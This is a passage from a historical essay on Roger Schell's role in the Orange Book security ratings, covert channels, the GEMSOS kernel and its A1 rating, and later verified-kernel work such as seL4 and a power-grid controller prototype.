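| C2 | The system logs each person's actions and clears old data from storage before reusing it | Testers look for obvious flaws in these controls too | Security packages for IBM mainframes |
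| B1 | Labels, with rules that users cannot override | A written model of the policy; testers study the design and code | A modified version of GCOS |
| B2 | Label rules cover every resource; users can be sure they are logging in to the real system | A formal model, a detailed design description and a search for covert channels | The Pentagon's Multics |
| B3 | A complete reference monitor, alarms and safe recovery after a crash | A small, simple core and a convincing argument that its design fits the model | Multics with the planned kernel |
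| A1 | None | A formal specification of the design, verified against the model | SCOMP and the SACDIN missile system |

A covert channel is a way to send information through something not meant to carry it. A Top Secret program could, for instance, signal "1" by keeping the processor busy for a moment and "0" by leaving it idle, and a Secret program could read the message by timing its own work. Designers cannot remove every such channel from a shared computer, so the Orange Book calls for finding the channels and estimating how fast each one can leak information. It treats a rate below one bit per second as acceptable in most settings.

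B3 and A1 systems do the same things, but A1 requires stronger evidence that they are secure. A B3 developer has to argue convincingly that the design fits the security model, while an A1 developer must write the design in a formal language and use mathematical methods, with approved software tools, to show that it fits. The A1 developer must also protect the master copy of the code from tampering and make sure that customers receive exactly that version. The Air Force team had tampered with such a master copy at MIT.

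According to Schell, each division was designed around an unstated threat. Division C was meant to protect against amateurs, such as a bored college student. Division B was for situations where an adversary might write malicious applications but guards and clearances protected the operating system. Division A was for those where the adversary could subvert the operating system itself. He thought that nobody who cared about their data should use anything below A. The threat of subversion helps explain the jump from B3 to A1, because a close account of what every part of a system is for may reveal a trap door that adding another feature would not.

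A1 requires less than Schell's description suggests. It calls for proof about the design, but only an informal demonstration that the code matches it. Early drafts of the Orange Book had a higher class, A2, which required formal verification of the source code and a development team with security clearances. The final version turned this into a section on possible future requirements, which also raises the question of whether the compiler can be trusted. An A1 rating was therefore strong evidence against a trap door in the kernel, but it did not rule out one planted by a clever programmer or by the kind of compiler that Karger and Schell had described.

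B1 was a compromise that Anderson called "training wheels" because it let customers get used to labels before they bought something stronger. A draft of May 1982 did not require B1 systems to stop a program from copying classified data into a file with a lower label. The final version restored that rule so that programmers would not have to write for different rules at B1 and B2. Schell still regarded B1 as little more than C2 with the appearance of label controls, because it required so little additional evidence.

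### Who wrote it, and who paid

Schell called the writing a committee effort in which he was the final technical authority. He credited Edwards with much of the framework. Sheila Brand, who worked for Edwards, ran the reviews and put the document together, and Schell said that she should count as its author. Lipner also names her as the primary author. In the printed acknowledgments, the Department of Defense credits Brand with directing the production and lists Schell among six "original architects", with Edwards, Nibaldi (by then Grace Hammonds), Peter Tasker of MITRE, Marvin Schaefer of the center and Theodore Lee of Sperry. The acknowledgments are consistent with Schell's account but do not show who had final technical authority.

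Schell argued that the government should pay for A1 evaluations, perhaps share the cost of B3 evaluations, and charge companies for anything lower. Officials could not find a proper way for the government to bill IBM for an evaluation, so the center evaluated every product for free.

Lipner's figures show 76 completed evaluations from 1984 to 1998, including some repeats for new versions of a product. Of these, 61 were at B1 or below and four were at A1. Schell would therefore have charged for most of the evaluations that the government paid for. His proposal would have saved the center money and staff time but would not have given companies more customers for A1 products.

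### Why the scheme faded

Schell retired from the Air Force in 1984. The center expected companies to earn a C2 rating, add labels to reach B1 and then move on to higher ratings. This did not happen, mainly, according to Schell, because the government did not buy the rated systems. He and his colleagues had assumed that military contracts would specify a rating, and companies had cooperated because they assumed the same.

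Digital Equipment began planning a secure kernel for its VAX computers in 1981 and had it in customer trials by late 1989. Lipner, who managed the project, cancelled it in 1990 because he saw too few buyers. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP, and its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent over B3. IBM built a B2 system for personal computers and gave it to Walker's consulting company. In 1987 a government committee, under the slogan "C2 by '92", required only C2 for systems that handled national security information, which left companies little reason to seek higher ratings.

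Lipner agrees that demand was weak but thinks customers had good reasons. Commercial buyers had no system of clearances and did not use the label controls. Banks worried more about someone altering their records than about someone reading them. Even in the military, the Naval Research Laboratory found that an electronic mail system built on Bell and LaPadula's rules was almost unusable.

A shared printer shows the difficulty. The program that runs it has to read Top Secret documents, so it needs a Top Secret label, but the rules forbid a program with that label to put a Secret document in the queue for a Secret printer. Designers had to exempt such programs from the rules, and somebody had to verify each one separately. The objection is serious, but it applies more to some uses than others. Lipner acknowledges informal reports that the label controls were useful on the Pentagon's Multics,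 where people mainly shared files and computing time.

High ratings also took so long to earn that the products went out of date. The formal tools were slow, and SCOMP's developers had to do much of the analysis by hand. BLACKER, an NSA system for securing a military network, spent about five years in evaluation before receiving an A1 rating in 1991. By the time the VAX kernel reached customers, its hardware was slow, it could not connect to an Ethernet network, and many people had moved from shared computers to workstations. Export controls would also have made it hard to sell abroad.

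Disputes also slowed evaluations at the lower classes. Early drafts had given real products as examples, but the center removed them, so evaluators had to work from the text alone. The 1982 draft had listed IBM's RACF package as a likely C2 product. RACF received only C1 in 1984, apparently because it did not clear old data from storage, which IBM's engineers thought would slow the system too much. Companies and evaluators argued over questions such as whether a channel between two programs counted as an "object", and posted more than 2,500 entries in an online forum. For C2 products, evaluators also demanded design documents that the Orange Book did not clearly require.

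The classes fitted some products badly from the start. Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, notes that they were explicitly for standalone computers, while companies were connecting theirs into networks. Each class also required a fixed set of features and evidence. *Musings on a Book of Orange*, a blog post written for the book's thirtieth anniversary, counts these fixed sets as a strength but adds that they worked poorly for other kinds of product. Even with very strong evidence that a simple device worked, a company could not get a high rating for it without including features the device might not need.

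Schell also blames the NSA for absorbing the center. In 1985 the agency merged computer security with communications security, and in 1990 it took over the center's research and evaluation work. Schell told Yost that within two years of the change, none of the leading experts were left. He had tried and failed to get the agency to create a career path for them. He speculated that the end of the Cold War contributed to the merger, but the first step came four years before the Berlin Wall fell. The loss of experts may well have made evaluations slower and worse, but it cannot be the main reason SCOMP sold so poorly, since companies and agencies could have bought it regardless of who worked at the center.

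Schell also complains that researchers opposed making the Orange Book a national standard because sponsors would conclude that A1 systems needed no further research. He had heard people take that position within the Defense Department, and he recalled a conference panel on how the book had discouraged research. Some researchers surely had a stake in the matter, but they also had technical objections, such as the trouble with exempt programs. Lipner thinks the Orange Book harmed research by drawing people into formal models that led nowhere. The researchers' opposition is the weakest of Schell's explanations, because the companies that gave up on high ratings did so for lack of sales.

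European countries had meanwhile written criteria that rated features and evidence separately, and companies had to have their products evaluated both by the center and in Europe. The Common Criteria, an international scheme signed in 1999, replaced both sets. Lipner reports that evaluated products fared no better than others once independent researchers began looking for flaws in the late 1990s. Few commercial products had ratings above B1, so this finding provides little evidence about A1 products. In 2014 the American branch of the scheme decided that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and limited itself to testing particular features.

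## GEMSOS, later posts and public views, 1984 to 2026

The design behind Schell's commercial kernel dates from his time teaching in Monterey, before he went to the NSA. Teaching left him restless because a university had no crises to manage. He told Yost that he used money from the CIA's research office, which was interested in operating systems, to pay someone else to teach half his classes. He and his students designed and prototyped the Secure Archival Storage System, a file server that would hold data at several classifications for other computers on a network.

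The microprocessor they used lacked the segments and rings they needed for protection, so they worked out how to add them with extra hardware, as Honeywell had done for SCOMP. They expected this to be a stopgap because Intel was going to build both features into its x86 chips. Ted Glaser, who had chaired the Anderson panel, was consulting for Intel and recommended that the company consult Schell too. By Schell's account, the original design had flaws that would have weakened a secure kernel, and Intel corrected them. He recalls the chip's architect describing Schell's influence as small but significant.

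### A lock that leaks

A file server of this kind may have to let a Top Secret program read a table that a Secret program keeps changing. Suppose the table gives an aircraft's latitude and longitude, and the Secret program updates them one after the other. If the Top Secret program reads the table between the two updates, it gets a position where the aircraft has never been. Normally, the reading program would set a lock to prevent the other program from changing the table during the read.

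As in the planned Multics kernel, malicious code in the Top Secret program could use such a lock to signal to the Secret one. If it can set or clear the lock 1,000 times a second, it leaks 1,000 bits a second, far more than the Orange Book allowed in a covert channel. Schell does not call this a covert channel, because a lock is an ordinary object and a kernel that lets both programs write to it has broken its own rules.

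Reed and Kanodia's event counts replace the lock with counters that the reader can only read. The full method needs two of them, both labeled Secret, one for changes begun and one for changes finished. The writer adds 1 to the first, makes its changes, and then adds 1 to the second. Suppose that seven changes have begun. The reader:

1. notes the number 7;
2. waits until the count of finished changes also reaches 7;
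3. copies the position;
4. checks the count of changes begun, keeps the copy if it is still 7, and otherwise starts over.

With a single count, advanced at the end of each change, a reader that started and finished during one slow change would read the same number twice and keep a false position. The method's drawback is that a writer that never stops making changes can keep the reader starting over forever. Schell told Yost he thinks any secure system built since then either uses event counts or is flawed.

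### Gemini Computers and its kernel

Another professor in Monterey, an electrical engineer, suggested starting a company. The engineer's students were building real-time control systems, and Schell had shown them how to structure the operating systems. The two men expected a market for several microcomputers working in parallel, and security was not yet the main aim. In *Resume of Roger R. Schell* (1978), Schell had already listed both parallel microcomputers and security among his research interests.

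Schell co-founded Gemini Computers, but he says he took no part in its daily business during his three years at the NSA, where he was deputy director of the center that later evaluated Gemini's product. Gemini's engineers worked from his published report on the storage system. He joined them full time after leaving the Air Force. Cynthia Irvine, whom he had mentored, also worked there before returning to the Naval Postgraduate School and becoming a distinguished professor, as she recalls in *Oral History Interview with Cynthia Irvine* (2025).

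The product was GEMSOS, the Gemini Multiprocessing Secure Operating System. When the label rules allow a program to use a segment, the kernel adds the segment's location, length and permitted uses to a table. The processor consults this table at each access, and the program cannot alter it.

Intel's chips have four privilege levels, called rings, but most operating systems use only two, one for the operating system and one for everything else. File systems, network code and device drivers often run with the same privileges as the code that enforces security, so a flaw in any of them can defeat the system's security. GEMSOS needs more than two rings because its kernel runs in the innermost one, with operating system services further out and applications beyond them.

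The kernel is also small because it enforces only the label rules. A diagram by Aesec (2010), the company that now owns GEMSOS, places file systems, audit logs and users' personal permissions in layers outside the kernel. A fault in those layers might let one Secret user read another's files, but it could not move Top Secret data into a Secret file. The center's *Trusted Network Interpretation* (1987), which extended the Orange Book to networks, provided for rating such components separately. It thanks two Gemini employees for their many contributions.

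Few other operating systems made much use of Intel's segments. When x86 moved to 64 bits, the new mode dropped most segment checks, so GEMSOS still depends on the older 32-bit mode.

### BLACKER and the A1 rating

Gemini at first aimed for Class B3, because it had nobody to do the formal verification that A1 required and saw no market for A1. The NSA's BLACKER program then became its first big customer. BLACKER encrypted traffic between computers on a military network, and its access controller decided which computers could communicate. According to Schell, the contractor, Unisys, had one version of the controller that was fast enough and another that was secure enough. He had heard, but wasn't sure, that Unisys asked the government which version it wanted.

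The center was already evaluating GEMSOS, so the government had Unisys approach Gemini. Unisys sent a specification that had far more about speed than about security. Schell suspects that Unisys did not want a startup to beat it. Gemini met both the speed and the security requirements, and BLACKER received its A1 rating in 1991.

The NSA also gave an A1 rating to the Gemini Trusted Network Processor, a product built on GEMSOS. Aesec's *Collected Resources* says GEMSOS was also used in a Pentagon system that linked IBM mainframes with terminals and in a guard in the British Ministry of Defence's office network. It calls GEMSOS the dominant high-assurance operating system of the Cold War, though the field had only four completed A1 evaluations. The A1 rating applies to an earlier version of GEMSOS, and Aesec has since moved the kernel to newer hardware.

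Schell made a second claim in *Dramatically Reducing Attack Surface Using Integrity MAC Security Kernel* (2020), slides for a seminar at Purdue University. He stated that about half a dozen systems built on security kernels ran for years, some for decades, under threat from hostile states without one reported security patch. That record is remarkable if it is complete. But Schell had used Enigma to argue that the absence of a known break proves nothing, and independent researchers have had few chances to attack these systems because they are so rare. The formal design work and the NSA's examination are better evidence of security.

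### The complaint about MISSI

Schell holds the NSA partly responsible for Gemini's lack of further customers. He told Yost that Gemini had 30 good prospects, all of which decided to wait for MISSI, a multilevel security program the NSA was developing. The NSA also certified systems, so customers expected it to approve its own product, while Gemini could not promise them approval. By his account, the NSA's product never came.

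He made the charge again in a 2014 interview with Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety. In the interview, *Roger Schell on long-term computer security research*, Schell cites David Bell's report that Dan Schnackenberg, who led Boeing's A1 work, believed MISSI had put all the A1 vendors out of business. Schell adds later projects such as NetTop and SELinux, none of which, he says, delivered verified high assurance. SELinux fits the pattern poorly, because it adds label controls to Linux and now runs on Android phones, so customers did at least get a working product.

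The complaint is more credible because two companies made it, but both had lost sales and had reason to blame a rival. Prospective customers could also have named MISSI as a polite excuse not to buy. Lipner, who cancelled Digital's kernel in 1990, blamed a lack of buyers. Gemini may well have lost some contracts because of MISSI, but that does not explain why demand was so weak elsewhere.

### Novell, Aesec and the university

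Schell then became corporate security architect at Novell, which made network software. One of his jobs was to get its products through an evaluation at Class C2, a rating he considered useless against a determined adversary. Novell also sent him to Russia in the 1990s to seek approval for its products. The officials he met wanted to know about "undisclosed functionality", their term for trap doors and other hidden code, and cared little about the features that the lower Orange Book classes rated. Half an hour before a talk in St. Petersburg, he learned from the printed program that he was the closing speaker at a conference on "the problem of Western software".

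While at Novell he also advised the Black Forest Group, a consortium of very large companies that admitted one member from each industry to avoid antitrust trouble. Its members wanted to trade online using digital certificates, which are used to confirm that an encryption key belongs to a particular company. A carmaker's representative pointed out that the company's electronic transactions in one day exceeded the market value of VeriSign, a leading seller of certificates, so VeriSign could never cover the loss if it made a mistake.

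The group designed a scheme in which each party would be liable for its own actions, and the computers issuing certificates would run on an A1-class system. A large bank tested the financial part with a commercial supplier, but without the A1-class system. Another company then bought the supplier and declared its contracts void, and the group gave up. Schell infers that the buyer wanted to stop the project, since he could see no other obvious reason for the purchase. This is weak evidence, because companies buy one another for many reasons that outsiders never learn.

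Schell founded Aesec in 2001, and the company acquired Gemini and GEMSOS in 2003, according to Ranum (2017) in *Building a secure operating system with Roger R. Schell*. He later became a professor of engineering practice at the University of Southern California, where he helped found a master's program in cybersecurity. Muehlhauser also writes in his introduction that the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology gave Schell their National Computer System Security Award, and that in 2012 he was in the first group inducted into the National Cyber Security Hall of Fame.

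The most recent dated event on Aesec's website is a talk at the Rochester Institute of Technology on December 1, 2023. According to its abstract, the talk was to be a history of the field by someone "who was there at the beginning", probably Schell.

### Is only the will missing?

Schell (2001) argued in the essay *Information security: science, pseudoscience, and flying pigs* that the science was strong but that the field lacked the "discipline, tenacity and will" to use it. Landwehr, another computer security researcher, offers a different explanation in slides on what the field has learned. His list of things that turned out to be hard includes writing down a security policy, designing usable interfaces, and getting research into products. Schell's explanation works better for the kernel, which several teams managed to build, than for the systems around it. The printers and electronic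 mail that caused trouble under the label rules needed better designs, not just more determination.

Muehlhauser asked Schell whether anyone had ever begun work on a security problem a decade or two before it became urgent, and suggested the "confinement problem" as an example. The problem, which Butler Lampson described in 1973, is how to stop a program from leaking the data it has to work on. Schell agreed but dated the start of the work earlier, to the Ware and Anderson reports, because he regards confinement as essentially the same problem as multilevel security.

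The example is weaker than it seems because the need was immediate. In 1971 the Air Force wanted Secret and Top Secret users to share a Pentagon computer. Only the defense against subversion came well ahead of its time, and Schell's team had to demonstrate subversion itself because it had no example of an enemy trap door.

He expects few other examples, because American executives earn less credit the longer an investment takes to pay off. He named Multics, whose designers anticipated cloud computing, and Intel's segments and rings, and said that neither earned a good return for the company that invested in it. Other companies later sold computing as a utility at enormous profit, though. Such early research can benefit society greatly even if the company that paid for it gains little, which is a reason for governments to fund it.

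### Six hard problems

The 2001 essay also listed problems that remained unsolved. Schell told Muehlhauser in 2014 that the list was still reasonable:

1. showing that hardware contains no trap doors;
2. showing the same for compilers and other development tools;
3. covert channels that use timing;
4. covert channels in networks that encrypt their traffic;
5. proving that source code matches its specification, and that machine code matches the source;
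6. attacks that stop a system from working.

The fifth has moved furthest, and much of the progress came before the interview. In 2009 a team in Australia verified seL4, a small operating system kernel. Heiser (2025), in *Will we ever have truly secure operating systems?*, describes a chain of proofs from an abstract model to the C source code and on to the machine code. An A1 evaluation required only an informal argument that the code matched the design. The proofs still do not cover the system's startup code or its use of several processors at once, and they model some of the memory hardware only abstractly.

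The proof about machine code also helps with the second problem. If a doctored compiler inserted a trap door into the kernel, as in the attack Karger and Schell described, the machine code would no longer match the source and the proof would fail. The proof protects only the kernel, and someone still has to trust the proof tools.

Timing channels have been harder to close. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. A Top Secret program can fill the cache or leave it alone, and a Secret program that runs next can read the signal by timing its own work. The remedy, called "time protection", is for the operating system to clear such hardware when it switches programs, or to divide it among them. Gernot Heiser (2021) thought it would not be very hard to prove that a chip leaves no traces behind, by showing that software can see each register or that a reset clears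 it. Shared parts that store nothing are harder to deal with, because a malicious program can still use them to signal on purpose, which is the kind of attack Schell has in mind. Heiser's research group, Trustworthy Systems, was still presenting work on time protection and verifying devices in March 2026.

Schell said in 2014 that research on verifying hardware was producing valuable results. He had put hardware first on his list in 2001, well before most people worried about it. A speaker quoted in the National Academies' *Beyond Spectre* (2019) recalled that in the 1980s people thought complete hardware security was neither possible nor necessary. Verifying a chip's design does not guarantee that the chip is secure, because the factory may build something different.

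On the sixth problem, Heiser lists availability among the properties proved for seL4, but such a proof cannot stop an attacker from flooding a network with traffic. Encrypted networks still have the fourth problem unless they disguise the size, timing and destination of messages, which uses up capacity.

Schell does not accept seL4 as a substitute for a security kernel. In his 2020 slides, he calls it a "shortcut" because its makers verified what it does without a formal security policy, so somebody must check the flow of information outside the kernel. This criticism is partly out of date, since Heiser also lists proofs of integrity and confidentiality. Schell is right that people have to configure seL4 correctly before those proofs protect anything, whereas GEMSOS has the label rules built in. In their summary of *Episode 3*, an IEEE Computer Society podcast with Schell as guest, the hosts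 state that no later design principle has achieved similar security (Blakley and Cranor, 2022). However, seL4 has stronger evidence that its code matches its specification than A1 ever required.

### A controller for the power grid

Schell also told Muehlhauser that researchers should build reference implementations, complete working examples of widely needed products that manufacturers could copy. He took the idea from Bell and proposed nine implementations, including a multilevel file server, a high-assurance version of Linux and a platform for critical infrastructure. He believes only building a system shows whether an idea works.

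In a magazine column, Schell (2017) urged the government to sponsor prototypes for the power grid, which he said could produce highly secure control systems in "only a couple years". The 2020 slides describe such a prototype. It runs OpenPLC, a free program for the industrial controllers that operate equipment such as generators, on top of GEMSOS in a laboratory at the University of California, Davis. The kernel uses Biba's integrity labels, so less trusted programs cannot alter more trusted ones. The software falls into four groups:

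| Group, from most to least trusted | Job | Share of the code |
|---|---|---|
| Physical control | Sends commands to the equipment and refuses unsafe ones | 0.7% |
| Supervisory control | Runs the controller's main program | 20.2% |
| Distributed control | Handles protected network connections | 2.7% |
| Public networks | Deals with the internet and other untrusted networks | 76.4% |

Only the first group can reach the equipment. An attacker who takes over the other 99.3 percent of the code can still send it commands, but the first group checks each one against a list of safe settings. The protection is therefore only as good as that list. It might prevent an attacker from destroying a generator, but the attacker could still cause a blackout with commands that are individually safe, such as switching the generator off.

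The prototype is evidence against the claim that a kernel cannot run useful industrial software. It does not resolve the objection that nobody will buy such a system, which GEMSOS and Digital's VAX kernel had already faced even though both were working products. On his last slide, Schell says that the need is clear and the technology is available, but manufacturers still have to adopt it.

### Vested interests and surveillance

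Schell says progress has been slow mainly because too many people benefit from insecure computers. Security companies earn billions from flaws in other companies' products. He told Yost that a vice president at an aerospace company had ordered a researcher to sit down and shut up about a reusable secure product, because the company made more money solving the same problem separately for each customer. He also says researchers would rather have open problems than solved ones. An Ivy League professor told him she would not make her students read papers that were not on the web.

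He also suspects governments of mixed motives, because intelligence agencies that have to defend computers also exploit flaws in other people's. The suspicion is reasonable in general, but GEMSOS does not fit it well, since the NSA gave a GEMSOS product the highest rating and used the kernel in BLACKER, its own encryption system.

Vested interests can explain why established companies did not sell secure systems, but not why newcomers with a better product failed to win customers. A simpler explanation is that most buyers cannot tell a secure system from an insecure one, and will not pay extra or wait years for a difference they cannot see. Schell told Yost that the law should require verifiable protection in critical infrastructure, and that this would cost little more than the weaker rules then before Congress. Such a law, his preferred remedy, would also address buyers' inability to judge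 security, but the five years BLACKER spent in evaluation make his cost estimate hard to believe.

Finally, Schell complains that governments spend billions on surveillance to catch attackers in weak systems and very little on making the systems strong. He argues that reading every message would not stop an adversary who had already planted a trap door. But monitoring can sometimes stop a spy from misusing files he is cleared to read, which a kernel cannot do. The Orange Book itself required audit logs from Class C2 upward. Most organizations also cannot replace their computers soon, so they have to monitor their existing ones.

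They also have to keep patching them, and flaws are getting easier to find. A speaker in *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* says AI analysis of code went from producing junk in early 2025 to finding critical vulnerabilities in early 2026. Schell appears to have made no public statement about AI. His argument against penetrate and patch still applies to such tools, because failing to find more flaws doesn't prove that none remain. But defenders can now find many more flaws before attackers do, and attackers can use the same tools on systems whose owners are slow to install patches.
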